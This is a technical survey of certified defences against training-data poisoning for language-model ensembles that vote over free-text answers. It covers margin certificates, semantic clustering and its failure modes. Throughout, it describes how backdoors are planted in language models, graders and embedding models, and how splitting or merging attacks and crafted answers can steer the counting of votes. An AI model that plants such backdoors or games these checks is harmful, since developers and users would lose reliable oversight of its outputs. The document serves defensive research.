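# Adversarial manipulation of semantic clustering when voting over free-text answers

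## Voting over free-text answers when some training data is poisoned

Voting over free-text answers combines several language models into one system. Each model answers the same question in its own words, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the system returns an answer from the largest group. If each model has learned from a separate part of the training data, voting also defends against data poisoning, the planting of malicious examples in training data. A few bad examples can reach only a few of the models, and the others outvote them. This defence comes with a mathematical guarantee when the possible answers form a fixed list, as when a system sorts photographs into ten classes. With free text, the guarantee also depends on the program that groups the answers, which makes mistakes that an attacker may be able to provoke.

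### Data poisoning

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker has to plant. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

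A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and ordinary testing tends to miss it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted with poisoned data that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. It survived the later, clean stages of training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious output in at most 0.06% of samples, and they matched unpoisoned models on a test of command-line skills. A developer therefore has reason to want a defence that works even if nobody finds the poison.

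### Partition ensembles and the margin rule

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built such a defence for image classifiers. They use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, to assign each example to one of several disjoint parts, or shards. The number depends only on that example, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different shard. They then train one model on each shard. In the resulting partition ensemble, every model classifies the input, and the class with the most votes wins.

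An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. Rewriting an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different shard. This holds only if training is deterministic. Otherwise a member's vote could differ between two training runs on the same shard. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seeds.

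The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single altered example gives the attacker full control of the affected member's answer. Souly and colleagues' attack with 100 documents failed, which suggests that this assumption is often far too pessimistic. But a guarantee that holds against full control also holds against partial control. The assumption also makes corrupted members easy to count, because an attacker who can make at most k changes can corrupt at most k members. The number k is usually called the poisoning budget.

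Now suppose the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The difference, *a* − *b*, is the margin. The most damaging thing a corrupted member can do is to desert the winner for the runner-up, which takes one vote from the first and gives one to the second. The margin shrinks by two. After k such defections it is still at least *a* − *b* − 2k, and the winner stays ahead if that number is positive, which is to say if

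*a* − *b* ≥ 2k + 1.

No other rival starts with more votes than the runner-up, so the same bound covers them all. (If ties go to the original winner, a margin of 2k is enough, and Levine and Feizi's theorem includes a term for this.) This kind of proof, which shows that no attacker within a stated budget can change a stated property of the output, is called a certificate.

If an ensemble of 13 members is asked for the highest mountain on Earth, eight might name Everest, three K2, one Kilimanjaro and one Mont Blanc. The margin is five, which is 2 × 2 + 1, so the certificate covers two changes. An attacker who moves two members from Everest to K2 brings the count to six against five and still loses. Moving a third member makes it five against six, and K2 wins. If all 13 members had agreed, the certificate would have covered six changes. No vote can do better, since an attacker with half the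 members can always win.

This arithmetic does not require the eight to be right. In this field, an honest answer is one from a member whose shard nobody has altered, and it may well be false. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the developer does not need clean data either. The developer counts votes from the data at hand, poisoned or not. If that data lies within k changes of the clean version, the clean version would have produced the same winner.

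With more shards, the ensemble can tolerate more corrupted members, but each member learns from less data and is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi's members were right 56% of the time with 50 shards, and the ensemble 70%. With 250 shards, the members were right 35% of the time and the ensemble 56%. The certificates also got weaker. Half of the test images were certified up to nine changes with 50 shards but only up to five with 250, because weak members disagree more, which shrinks the voting margin. On MNIST, the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, going from 1,200 shards to 3,000 raised the number of changes certified for half of the images from 448 to 509. A large ensemble helps only if its members still agree with one another, which is much harder to achieve when they answer in sentences.

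Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to language models. Their members all start from the same pretrained model, and only the later training data is divided into shards, so the certificates cover only that later data. A backdoor in the shared base model would reach every member, and the persistence reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes this a practical concern.

In practice, the vote can withstand more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of a preference dataset (pairs of better and worse responses, used to align a model) so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen company or topic. An ensemble of 20 can certify robustness to at most nine changes, far fewer than the attack made. Even so, in the worst case they report, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the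 ensemble.

### Why counting identical strings fails

The margin rule requires knowing when two members have voted for the same answer. This is trivial for class labels but harder for sentences. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. When the question is which mountain is highest, one response may be "Mount Everest", another "Everest is the highest" and a third "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name. A program that compares strings would count these as three different answers.

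On that basis, three of the eight Everest members among the 13 voters might write "Mount Everest", two might write "Everest is the highest", and the other three might each use their own wording, while all three K2 members write "K2". The two leading strings would then tie at three votes each. There would be no certificate even without an attack, and one corrupted member would be enough to make K2 the winner. Corrupted members can also agree on a wording in advance, so their votes never scatter as honest members' votes can.

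Ghitu and Wicker let an ensemble vote on phrases of *m* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and count every distinct phrase as a separate class. The margin rule remains valid for any *m*. With phrases of 5 to 20 tokens, few distinct phrases may receive votes, and useful margins can survive. But when the members vote on whole responses, each backs a slightly different text out of a very large set of possibilities, and the margins may become too weak to certify much. Refusals were an exception. Well-aligned models tend to refuse dangerous requests in the same stock sentence, so certificates grew stronger later in the response, where the members had fallen back on boilerplate.

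The same problem arises outside research on poisoning, when people sample one model many times and take a majority vote to improve accuracy. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GCoT-Decoding* that standard majority voting does not apply to open-ended tasks because exact matches are rare. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) had to count stretches of wording that the responses shared in order to run such a vote on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. This method matches "Mount Everest" with "Everest is the highest", but not with "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name.

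Voting on each token as the response is written can avoid the problem, because tokens form a fixed list. This is Ghitu and Wicker's main method, but it certifies only short stretches of text. With 20 shards and a 1-billion-parameter model, the stretch they could certify as unchangeable averaged about six tokens for a budget of one change and half a token for a budget of nine. The method is also slow, because all members must finish voting on one token before any can begin the next.

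Refining the vote itself does not help with whole answers either. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) obtains larger certificates from the same members by adding a second round, in which each member votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. This requires every member to score every candidate, and a member that has only written a sentence does not provide those scores.

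### Stability and validity

Whether six tokens is too little protection depends on what the protection is against. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties. An output is *stable* under a budget of k if no attacker within that budget can change it at all. It is *valid* if no attacker within that budget can make the system produce an output from a set named in advance as harmful.

Their examples show why both stability and validity are needed. In a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate and heat the solution to 60°C, a slightly different quantity or compound may ruin the procedure, so the answer needs to be stable. In advice on cleaning a kitchen surface, the choice between "You" and "To" as the first word hardly matters, but the answer needs to be valid, which means never recommending mixing bleach with ammonia.

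Validity is usually easier to certify than stability. With the 13 members, for example, the attacker needs three defections to overturn Everest in favour of K2, which already has three votes, but five to install Mount Fuji, which nobody named, because four would only produce a tie at four votes each. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, the same 1-billion-parameter model resisted a named harmful continuation for about 21 tokens on average at a budget of one change and about nine tokens at a budget of nine, though they sampled at a somewhat lower temperature (less randomly) than in the stability test.

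When the vote is over meanings, stability and validity both need looser definitions. Stability should require only that poisoning cannot change the *meaning* of the winning answer, so a change from "Mount Everest" to "Everest is the highest" is acceptable. Validity should likewise require only that no text with a specified harmful meaning reaches the user.

### Grouping by meaning

The natural fix is to count meanings instead of strings. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) explicitly describes clustering as playing the same role for open-ended text that majority voting plays for short answers. The procedure has three steps, and designers have made different choices at each.

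1. A pairwise test judges whether two answers mean the same. It may compare numerical summaries of the two texts, called embeddings, or ask whether each text follows from the other.
2. A grouping rule turns the pairwise results into groups. Luo and colleagues take the answers in order and put each into the first existing group it resembles closely enough, or into a new group if there is none. This is greedy clustering. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, instead merge the closest answers step by step and stop at the widest gap between successive merges.
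3. The system picks one text from the winning group, the representative, and shows it to the user. Ahmed and Elafifi choose the most central answer in the group, Luo and colleagues the earliest.

The first two steps make up the clusterer. All three systems draw their answers from a single model and assume that none is malicious, so their results are evidence that grouping by meaning can be useful, but they don't establish that it is safe.

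Safety is in doubt because the derivation of the margin rule assumes that a corrupted member changes only its own vote. This holds when votes are labels, since an honest vote for Everest remains a vote for Everest whatever the corrupted member writes. But when a clusterer does the counting, an honest answer's group can depend on which other answers are present and the order in which they arrive. One poisoned answer may then move several honest votes, so a margin of 2k + 1 is no longer enough by itself to prove safety.

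This allows two attacks. In a *splitting attack*, a poisoned answer splits honest answers with the same meaning into several groups. If the eight Everest votes fall into two groups of four, K2 needs only two more votes to win. In a *merging attack*, a poisoned answer joins a group with a different meaning, or merges two groups that differ in meaning. Merging can do harm even when the honest group wins, because the system may show the poisoned answer from that group.

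### Corrupted shards, passages and agents

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from two related settings. In the first, a language model answers questions from documents retrieved by a search engine, and the attacker controls some of them. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, let the attacker replace a limited number of retrieved documents with arbitrary content. The model answers once from each document in isolation, so each bad document corrupts one answer. They, too, call a meaningful majority vote over free-form language "far from trivial". Xiang and colleagues set a similar limit and assume the attacker knows the entire defence.

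The second setting is a committee of AI agents. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, assume that at most *f* of *n* agents are corrupt, and that these may submit any text and coordinate with one another. The honest agents receive the same evidence and express the same meaning in different words.

Corrupted shards, passages and agents all pose the same problem for the vote. A clusterer has to count texts when up to a fixed number of them can be arbitrary and the rest are honest. A proof that assumes only this limit applies to all three cases.

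Xu and colleagues separate attackers who write before seeing the honest answers from those who write afterwards. In the worst case, a data poisoner belongs in the second group, even though the poisoning precedes the question. Certificates conventionally allow for an attacker who knows the training data and every detail of the training procedure. If training and sampling are deterministic, such an attacker could train the honest members privately and read their answers to any question chosen in advance.

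Attack success rates measured with corrupt agents carry over to poisoned training data less well than proofs do, because a corrupt agent submits its text directly. A poisoner has to get a model to produce the text through its training data, which may be much harder.

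## How answers are grouped by meaning, and how often the grouping errs

The usual way to group answers by meaning comes from research on detecting when a language model is making things up. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) asked a model the same question several times and measured how much its answers disagreed. Since differences in wording do not count as disagreement, they first grouped the answers by meaning and then computed the entropy of the groups. This measure, which they called semantic entropy, is zero when all answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more.

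*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a simpler version in which each group's weight is its share of the answers. That is also its share of a vote, so a voting system can use the grouping step unchanged.

### Greedy clustering by mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each entails the other, which is called mutual entailment. They judged entailment with a classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa-large trained on sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

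1. The program puts the question in front of every answer. "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.
2. The first answer opens the first group.
3. The program compares the next answer with the first member of the first group. The classifier runs once in each direction, and the answer joins only if both verdicts are "entailment".
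4. If the answer does not match, the program tries the first member of the next group. An answer that matches no group opens a new one.

The method is greedy, meaning the program never revises an earlier placement. It saves work by comparing each answer with only one member per group. Thirteen answers form 78 pairs, but if they all agree, 12 comparisons are enough. Farquhar and colleagues justify the shortcut by pointing out that an answer with the same meaning as one member of a group has the same meaning as all of them. It shouldn't matter which member the program uses, so they arbitrarily pick the first.

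For sentence-length answers, they replaced the small classifier with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, and prompted it to classify whether one answer entailed the other. Its classifications agreed well with those of human raters.

### Looser and stricter matching

Later systems kept this outline but changed details that matter to an attacker, including which group member a new answer is compared with. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a match with "a sample" in the group, without specifying which. An answer that doesn't belong can enter a group of eight most easily if it can match any member, less easily if it must match the first, and least easily if it must match all eight.

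In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 million claims from the output of 27 language models. Their condition for joining a group was the easiest to meet, since a claim only had to entail, and be entailed by, at least one member. They then used a second clustering method to break up the larger groups, presumably because matching on any one member had let some grow too large.

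Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, suspected that matching a new answer to a single answer in a group let irrelevant answers in. They instead score the new answer against every answer in each group and average the scores. The new answer joins the group with the highest average, unless that average is below the score for opening a new group. With their settings, that score is 1/3 when one group exists, 1/5 with two and 1/7 with three. Each additional group therefore makes it easier for later answers to join an existing one, and corrupted members can create additional groups.

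Designers also disagree about whether entailment has to run both ways. Requiring both directions separates answers that most people would accept as the same. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One answer was "in 1998" and two were "on 1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program made two groups. In an example from Kaur and colleagues, the same rule separates "Paris" from a longer answer that names Paris and also calls the city iconic and more than 2,000 years old.

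Kaur and colleagues therefore accept entailment in either direction. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar rule when they checked facts in biographies with DeBERTa, which missed more true entailments than the larger models. They accepted a pair if at least one answer entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Both rules group the two BSkyB dates together, but they also accept any answer that repeats a correct one and adds something to it, even if the addition is harmful.

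*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) groups models' answers to questions about medical images without the one-by-one procedure. It first tests pairs of answers and links any two that entail each other, then treats all answers joined by a chain of links as one group. This method, called connected-component clustering, gives the same groups whatever order the answers come in. However, two answers that don't match each other can share a group if other answers connect them. *HEDGE* adds a filter for contradictions to keep opposites from merging.

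### Grouping by embeddings

An embedding is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer picks a threshold and counts two answers as the same if their similarity is above it. This takes much less computation than checking entailment, because the embedding model processes each answer once rather than every pair.

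The same grouping rules can use a similarity threshold. Luo and colleagues use it for greedy clustering. Gautam and colleagues link two answers if their similarity reaches the threshold or if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and treat each connected component as a group. They choose the threshold that makes their hallucination detector most accurate, which may not be the one that best reproduces the groups a person would make. Because of the neighbour condition, whether two answers are linked can depend on which other answers are present.

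DBSCAN, a general-purpose clustering method from the 1990s, lets an answer extend a group only if it has a minimum number of neighbours within a chosen radius. A stray answer between two groups therefore does not merge the two groups if it has few neighbours, but an answer close to many members of both still does. HDBSCAN, a later version, works across a range of radii and keeps the groups that persist.

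Ahmed and Elafifi's step-by-step merging is a form of hierarchical clustering, in which the designer has to define the distance between groups. Measuring between the two nearest members and stopping at a fixed distance gives the same result as connected components, while measuring between the two farthest members requires every pair in a group to be close. Ahmed and Elafifi stop at the widest gap rather than at a fixed distance, so a new answer can shift the cut-off for all the others.

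### Why matching is not transitive

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Mutual entailment is transitive because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and the same steps in reverse show that C entails A. It is also symmetric, and every statement entails itself. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and it sorts any collection into groups in exactly one way. If a clusterer's test had these properties, the groups would be the same whether an answer had to match the first member, any member or all members, and regardless of the order in which answers were processed.

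A classifier judges each pair separately, so its verdicts on three pairs need not be consistent in this way. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Their test is slightly "soft", meaning it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, and several small differences can add up to a large one. They also concede that the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They saw no noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences they inspected usually looked clear-cut, but they left the issue for future algorithms to improve.

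Matching answers by one-way entailment would not be transitive even if the classifier never made a mistake. "Everest, which lies entirely in Nepal" entails "Everest", and so does "Everest, which lies entirely in China". The short answer therefore matches both long ones, which contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues' check for contradictions does not keep the long answers out of the same group if the program compares each new answer only with the group's first member and the short answer is first.

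With embeddings, the failure occurs because the angles between matching answers can add up. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 allows two matching answers to be about 26 degrees apart. A second match can add another 26 degrees, so the similarity between the first and third answers may be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. After four links the angle can exceed 90 degrees, making the similarity negative. Raising the threshold reduces the maximum angle per link, but any threshold below 1 still allows drift.

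### Three answers in six orders

Suppose the question is how high Mount Everest is, and the ensemble produces these answers:

- A: "8,849 metres"
- B: "about 8,850 metres"
- C: "roughly 8,900 metres"

A test that tolerates some rounding may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The table shows the resulting groups when each answer joins the first group it matches. "AB + C" means A and B share a group and C is alone.

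| An answer joins if it matches | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first member | AB + C | AB + C | ABC | ABC | BC + A | BC + A |
| any member | ABC | AB + C | ABC | ABC | BC + A | ABC |
| all members | AB + C | AB + C | AB + C | BC + A | BC + A | BC + A |
| through a chain of links | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC |

Only the chain rule gives the same result in every order, because it always groups A and C together even though the test rejected that pair. None of these rules is correct in every case, since whether "8,849 metres" and "roughly 8,900 metres" are the same answer depends on what the user needs the figure for.

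The differences can decide a vote without any attacker. In an ensemble of 13, four members might answer A, one B, three C, and five 8,611 metres, the height of K2. By the first-member rule, the result depends on which of the three Everest wordings comes first. If it is B, all eight Everest answers form one group and win by eight to five. If it is A, the A and B answers form a group of five, which ties with K2's height. If it is C, the Everest answers split into two groups of four and K2's height wins. In a random order, the right height therefore wins outright with probability 1/8, ties with probability 1/2 and loses with probability 3/8.

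Sorting the answers by a fixed rule before grouping would make the outcome repeatable, but not necessarily correct. A corrupted member could also try to word its answer so that it sorts into an advantageous position.

### How often the test and the grouping go wrong

Most measurements of a clusterer's accuracy come from uncertainty estimation, where all the answers are honest. Kuhn and colleagues checked their mutual-entailment test by hand on 300 samples from each of two question-answering datasets. The test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% of the time on CoQA, where the questions are about a passage of text. If the TriviaQA rate applied to every pair of answers from 13 members, the test would misjudge five or six of the 78 pairs.

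The test was much less accurate when the answers were worse. Kuhn and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. For these answers, the test was right in only 61% of 100 hand-checked verdicts. It may also err more often in partition ensembles, because each member learns from a small part of the data and may well write worse answers than one model trained on everything.

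Harmless rewording causes errors too. *HEDGE* lists sensitivity to paraphrasing among the drawbacks of clustering by entailment. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two answers correctly describe what happens when ice is heated, but fail the test for mutual entailment because they present the information in a different order. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. This may work well for measuring uncertainty, but it does not help with voting because it does not identify which answers belong together.

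The damage from a few wrong verdicts depends on the grouping rule. Suppose that in a vote on the highest mountain, eight answers name Everest and three name K2, which makes 8 × 3 = 24 pairs with one answer from each group. If the test wrongly accepted each pair with a probability of 1%, independently, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. A single false match merges the two groups under connected components but moves only one vote under the first-member rule.

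Missed matches have the opposite effect. Suppose the test misses 10% of true matches. With connected components, an honest Everest answer is cut off only if the test misses all of its matches with the others, which would be very rare. If an answer has to match every member, the eighth Everest answer must pass seven tests, and it fails at least one 52% of the time if errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, since an odd wording will probably fail against many other answers. Still, rules that protect against splitting are generally more vulnerable to merging, and vice versa.

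McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared whole groupings made by a program with those made by a person. They collected 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each of 131 questions with several correct short answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had one annotator sort the responses by meaning. They measured the share of response pairs for which the program and the annotator agreed on whether the two belonged together.

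| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, small classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, best of four radii | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, worst of four radii | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Mutual entailment did best by this measure. DBSCAN with a well-chosen radius came close, and slightly outperformed it on one of the other two measures for questions with several meanings. But DBSCAN did much worse with the worst radius than with the best, and someone has to choose the radius before seeing the answers.

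The right-hand column is the most informative for a vote. The annotator had put all 100 responses in one group, so every disagreement is a split. If a program keeps 89% of pairs together, its largest group must contain at least 89% of the responses, since smaller groups could not supply that many pairs. The small classifier therefore lost at most 11% of the votes on average, and GPT-4o-mini at most 20%. In a unanimous ensemble of 13, that would put one to three answers outside the main group. If those answers ended up together, a certificate that counted the groups like labels would shrink from six changes to five, four or three. That loss is tolerable, but these were very short answers from one model, and the average may include a few questions on which the grouping failed completely.

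Longer texts are harder to assess, partly because people disagree about them. Wright and colleagues had a language model rate 15,000 samples from their groups. It gave an average quality rating of 4.17 out of 5 and judged that 13.79% of the ungrouped claims it checked should have been in the group. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68. But the ratings of the two people who judged quality correlated at only 0.44 before a third person broke their ties, so the human ratings were not a firm standard for checking the model.

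### Computer programs as a test case

Grouping can be checked more reliably for program code, because one can run two programs and see whether they do the same thing. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) grouped programs that language models had written for the same task. They first tried DeBERTa, a small entailment classifier like the one Kuhn and colleagues used. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL (database query) tasks, it put all the programs into one group, even though many of them did different things. A vote based on these groups would look unanimous but give the developer no useful information.

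Bouchard and colleagues then asked a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whether two programs would produce the same outputs, and used its answers to cluster the programs greedily. This time the groups were mostly sound. Among the Python groups with more than one member, 96.1% contained only programs that gave identical outputs on the test inputs. For SQL, they could check only whether a group's members all passed or all failed, which was true of 93.1% or 96.7% of groups with more than one member, depending on which model wrote the queries.

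Splits were more common than false merges. Between 10.3% and 17.9% of the Python programs were outside the largest group of programs that behaved identically. For SQL the figure was 42.4% to 45.1%, which is an upper limit because two queries can pass the same tests and still differ.

Bouchard and colleagues describe splits as conservative errors because they make a system look less certain than it is. This is reasonable when the aim is to warn users about doubtful output. In a vote, however, splitting the leading answer's votes may let a smaller rival that stays together win. Figures from uncertainty research therefore don't automatically apply to voting, even when the clusterer is the same.

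### What shuffling shows about the worst case

*Functional Entropy* also includes a direct test of whether the order of the programs matters. Bouchard and colleagues took 100 problems in each of four settings (Python and SQL, each with a strong and a weak model writing the programs) and repeated the grouping ten times with the programs in random order. Each time they measured how well the resulting confidence scores separated correct programs from incorrect ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

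The effect of order was small. Across the ten runs, the AUROC of the two scores that depend on grouping usually varied by two to four percentage points, and by seven in the worst case. These figures may overstate the effect of order, because a third score, which counts how many programs match the original one and so cannot depend on order, also varied by two to six points. That variation came only from the judging model, whose output for the same pair was not always the same.

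Because of this randomness, the program may count the same honest votes differently from one run to the next, even without poisoning. A certificate therefore requires grouping, like training, to be deterministic.

In the shuffling test, each problem had one original program and ten further samples. Only the samples were shuffled, so the original always opened the first group. This limit matters more for voting than for uncertainty, because in the Everest example the answer that opens the first group decides the whole vote. Ten runs also cover very few of the 3.6 million possible orders of the ten samples.

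More runs would make the average more precise, but a certificate has to hold for a particular question in the worst case. If one question in a hundred resembled the Everest example and the other 99 had clear-cut groups, changing the order would hardly move the average, but an attacker would pick that one question. The attacker also wouldn't have to wait for an honest member to write an in-between answer like "about 8,850 metres", since a corrupted member could supply it.

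A developer can check whether order affects the grouping of a given set of answers without shuffling them. For an ensemble of 13, testing all 78 pairs in both directions takes only 156 classifier runs. If the answers fall into separate groups, with every pair inside a group matching and no pair matching across groups, then all the rules in the table give the same result in every order. This holds only for the answers tested. If an attacker replaces one of them with text of their own, the verdicts on up to 12 of the 78 pairs may change.

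## The view that a group of answers can be counted like a label

The margin rule fails when one answer can change how the program groups the others. A designer can prevent this by using a fixed function that assigns each answer to a class independently of the other answers. The program then counts the answers in each class. This makes the vote ordinary classification, so a margin of 2k + 1 protects the winning class against k changes.

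The main attraction of this view is that the function doesn't have to be accurate, since every method of grouping by meaning that researchers have measured makes mistakes.

### The proof

The function *g* takes the question and one answer and returns a class. Suppose *g* puts *a* answers in the largest class and *b* in the second largest, and the attacker can change at most *k* training examples.

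1. At most k members change their answers. Every other member writes exactly the same text as before.
2. Since *g* looks only at the question and that text, it puts each unchanged answer in the same class as before.
3. The attacker therefore moves at most k votes, which is all that the margin rule assumes. If *a* − *b* ≥ 2k + 1, the winner stays ahead.

Levine and Feizi's theorem already covers this case. It requires each member to output a whole number as a deterministic function of its shard and the input. A language model followed by *g* meets this requirement once the program numbers the possible classes by a fixed rule. The theorem sets no upper limit on the number of classes.

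The proof does not assume that *g* groups answers correctly. Suppose two of the eight Everest answers from the 13 members voting on the highest mountain use the name "Sagarmatha", and *g* wrongly puts them in a separate class. Everest then leads K2 by six votes to three, and the certificate shrinks from two changes to one but remains true. If *g* instead put Everest and K2 in the same class, that class would have 11 votes and a certificate of four changes. The certificate would be true but less useful, since it would guarantee only that the winner is one of the two mountains.

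The attacker may also know *g* in full and write text designed to fool it. This doesn't help them win the vote, because the proof already allows each corrupted member to vote for any class.

### Conditions on the function

The proof needs three things from *g*:

- It is deterministic.
- The attacker cannot reach the data it was trained on.
- Its verdict on one answer never depends on the other answers.

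If *g* is a language model, it is not deterministic in practice even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to batching. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token.

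Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens by running a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Running the text alone twice changed nothing. Rare changes add up over a long answer, however, and on a set of maths problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

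Batching can also make *g* depend on the other answers. If the program sends all 13 answers to *g* in one batch and pads them to the length of the longest, a corrupted member could change the arithmetic for every answer by writing a very long one, which might move a borderline honest answer into another class. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a more direct attack on models that send each token to one of several specialised subnetworks. Each subnetwork has limited room, so an attacker's text can take places that another text in the batch would have used.

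Engineers can prevent both problems. The simplest way is to run *g* on one answer at a time. A faster option is a system like *CoRun* (2026), which keeps the shape of the computation fixed and comes with a proof that a request produces the same tokens whatever else the server is processing. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of earlier methods that make each operation insensitive to batch size.

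### Poisoning the function itself

If *g* was trained on data the attacker can poison, one poisoned example may change how *g* classifies all 13 answers. The poisoning budget then no longer limits how many votes change.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on language models that grade other models' text. They planted a trigger in the grader's training data and trained the attacker's own model to write that trigger. Poisoning 1% of the grader's data tripled the attacker's score. With 10% poisoned, a model meant to catch toxic prompts let them through 89% of the time.

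In a vote, a trigger in the corrupted answers would add little, since the corrupted members can already vote for any class. A trigger in the question would be worse because *g* takes the question as input with every answer, so the trigger could make it misclassify the honest ones. A function built on embeddings is also vulnerable to backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes how to plant them in the embedding models used for search by poisoning their training pairs, without knowing the model's architecture or weights.

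Tong and colleagues reduced their attack's success to almost zero by averaging the weights of several models, but this defence has no certificate. Levine and Feizi's work suggests a safer rule. In a variant for attackers who can change only the labels of images, they divide only the labels into shards and let every member learn from all the images, which is safe because the attacker cannot alter the images. By the same reasoning, *g* may learn from any data the attacker cannot alter, or consist of hand-written rules.

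A developer without such data could train a separate copy of *g* on each shard and use it only on that shard's answer. One poisoned example would then corrupt only one member and its copy of *g*, and therefore only one vote. The copies would probably be less accurate because each would be trained on less data.

### Why pairwise clustering does not qualify

The usual clusterer breaks the condition that *g* must ignore the other answers, because it places each answer by comparing it with earlier ones.

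Step 2 of the proof then fails, because an honest member can write exactly the same text and end up in a different group. In the earlier example about the height of Everest, "8,849 metres" and "roughly 8,900 metres" share a group if "about 8,850 metres" started it. If the member who wrote "about 8,850 metres" writes something else, the other two answers end up in different groups, so one changed answer moves other members' votes.

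Rounding each height to the nearest 500 metres, by contrast, is a fixed function. In the earlier vote, the eight Everest heights all round to 9,000 and the five K2 heights to 8,500, whatever order they arrive in. The margin is three votes, so the winner is certified to stay the same if any one answer is changed.

Rounding also makes sameness transitive, since two heights count as the same only if they round to the same number. But it creates an arbitrary boundary. Heights of 8,740 and 8,760 metres fall into different classes although they differ by only 20 metres, while 8,760 and 9,200 fall into the same class. Any fixed function that separates some answers has boundaries like this, and the developer has to choose them before seeing the answers.

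### Certifying against a named output

Ghitu and Wicker certify validity with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation. It bounds the number of votes an attacker must move to make a specific harmful output, the target, win.

The attacker can make the target win with the fewest changed votes by taking each vote from whichever rival is in the lead and giving it to the target. Suppose the 20 members of an office assistant vote on which of four tools to use, the target loses ties, and the attacker wants the assistant to delete the mailbox.

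| Tool | Start | 1 moved | 2 moved | 3 moved | 4 moved | 5 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Create draft | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Search contacts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
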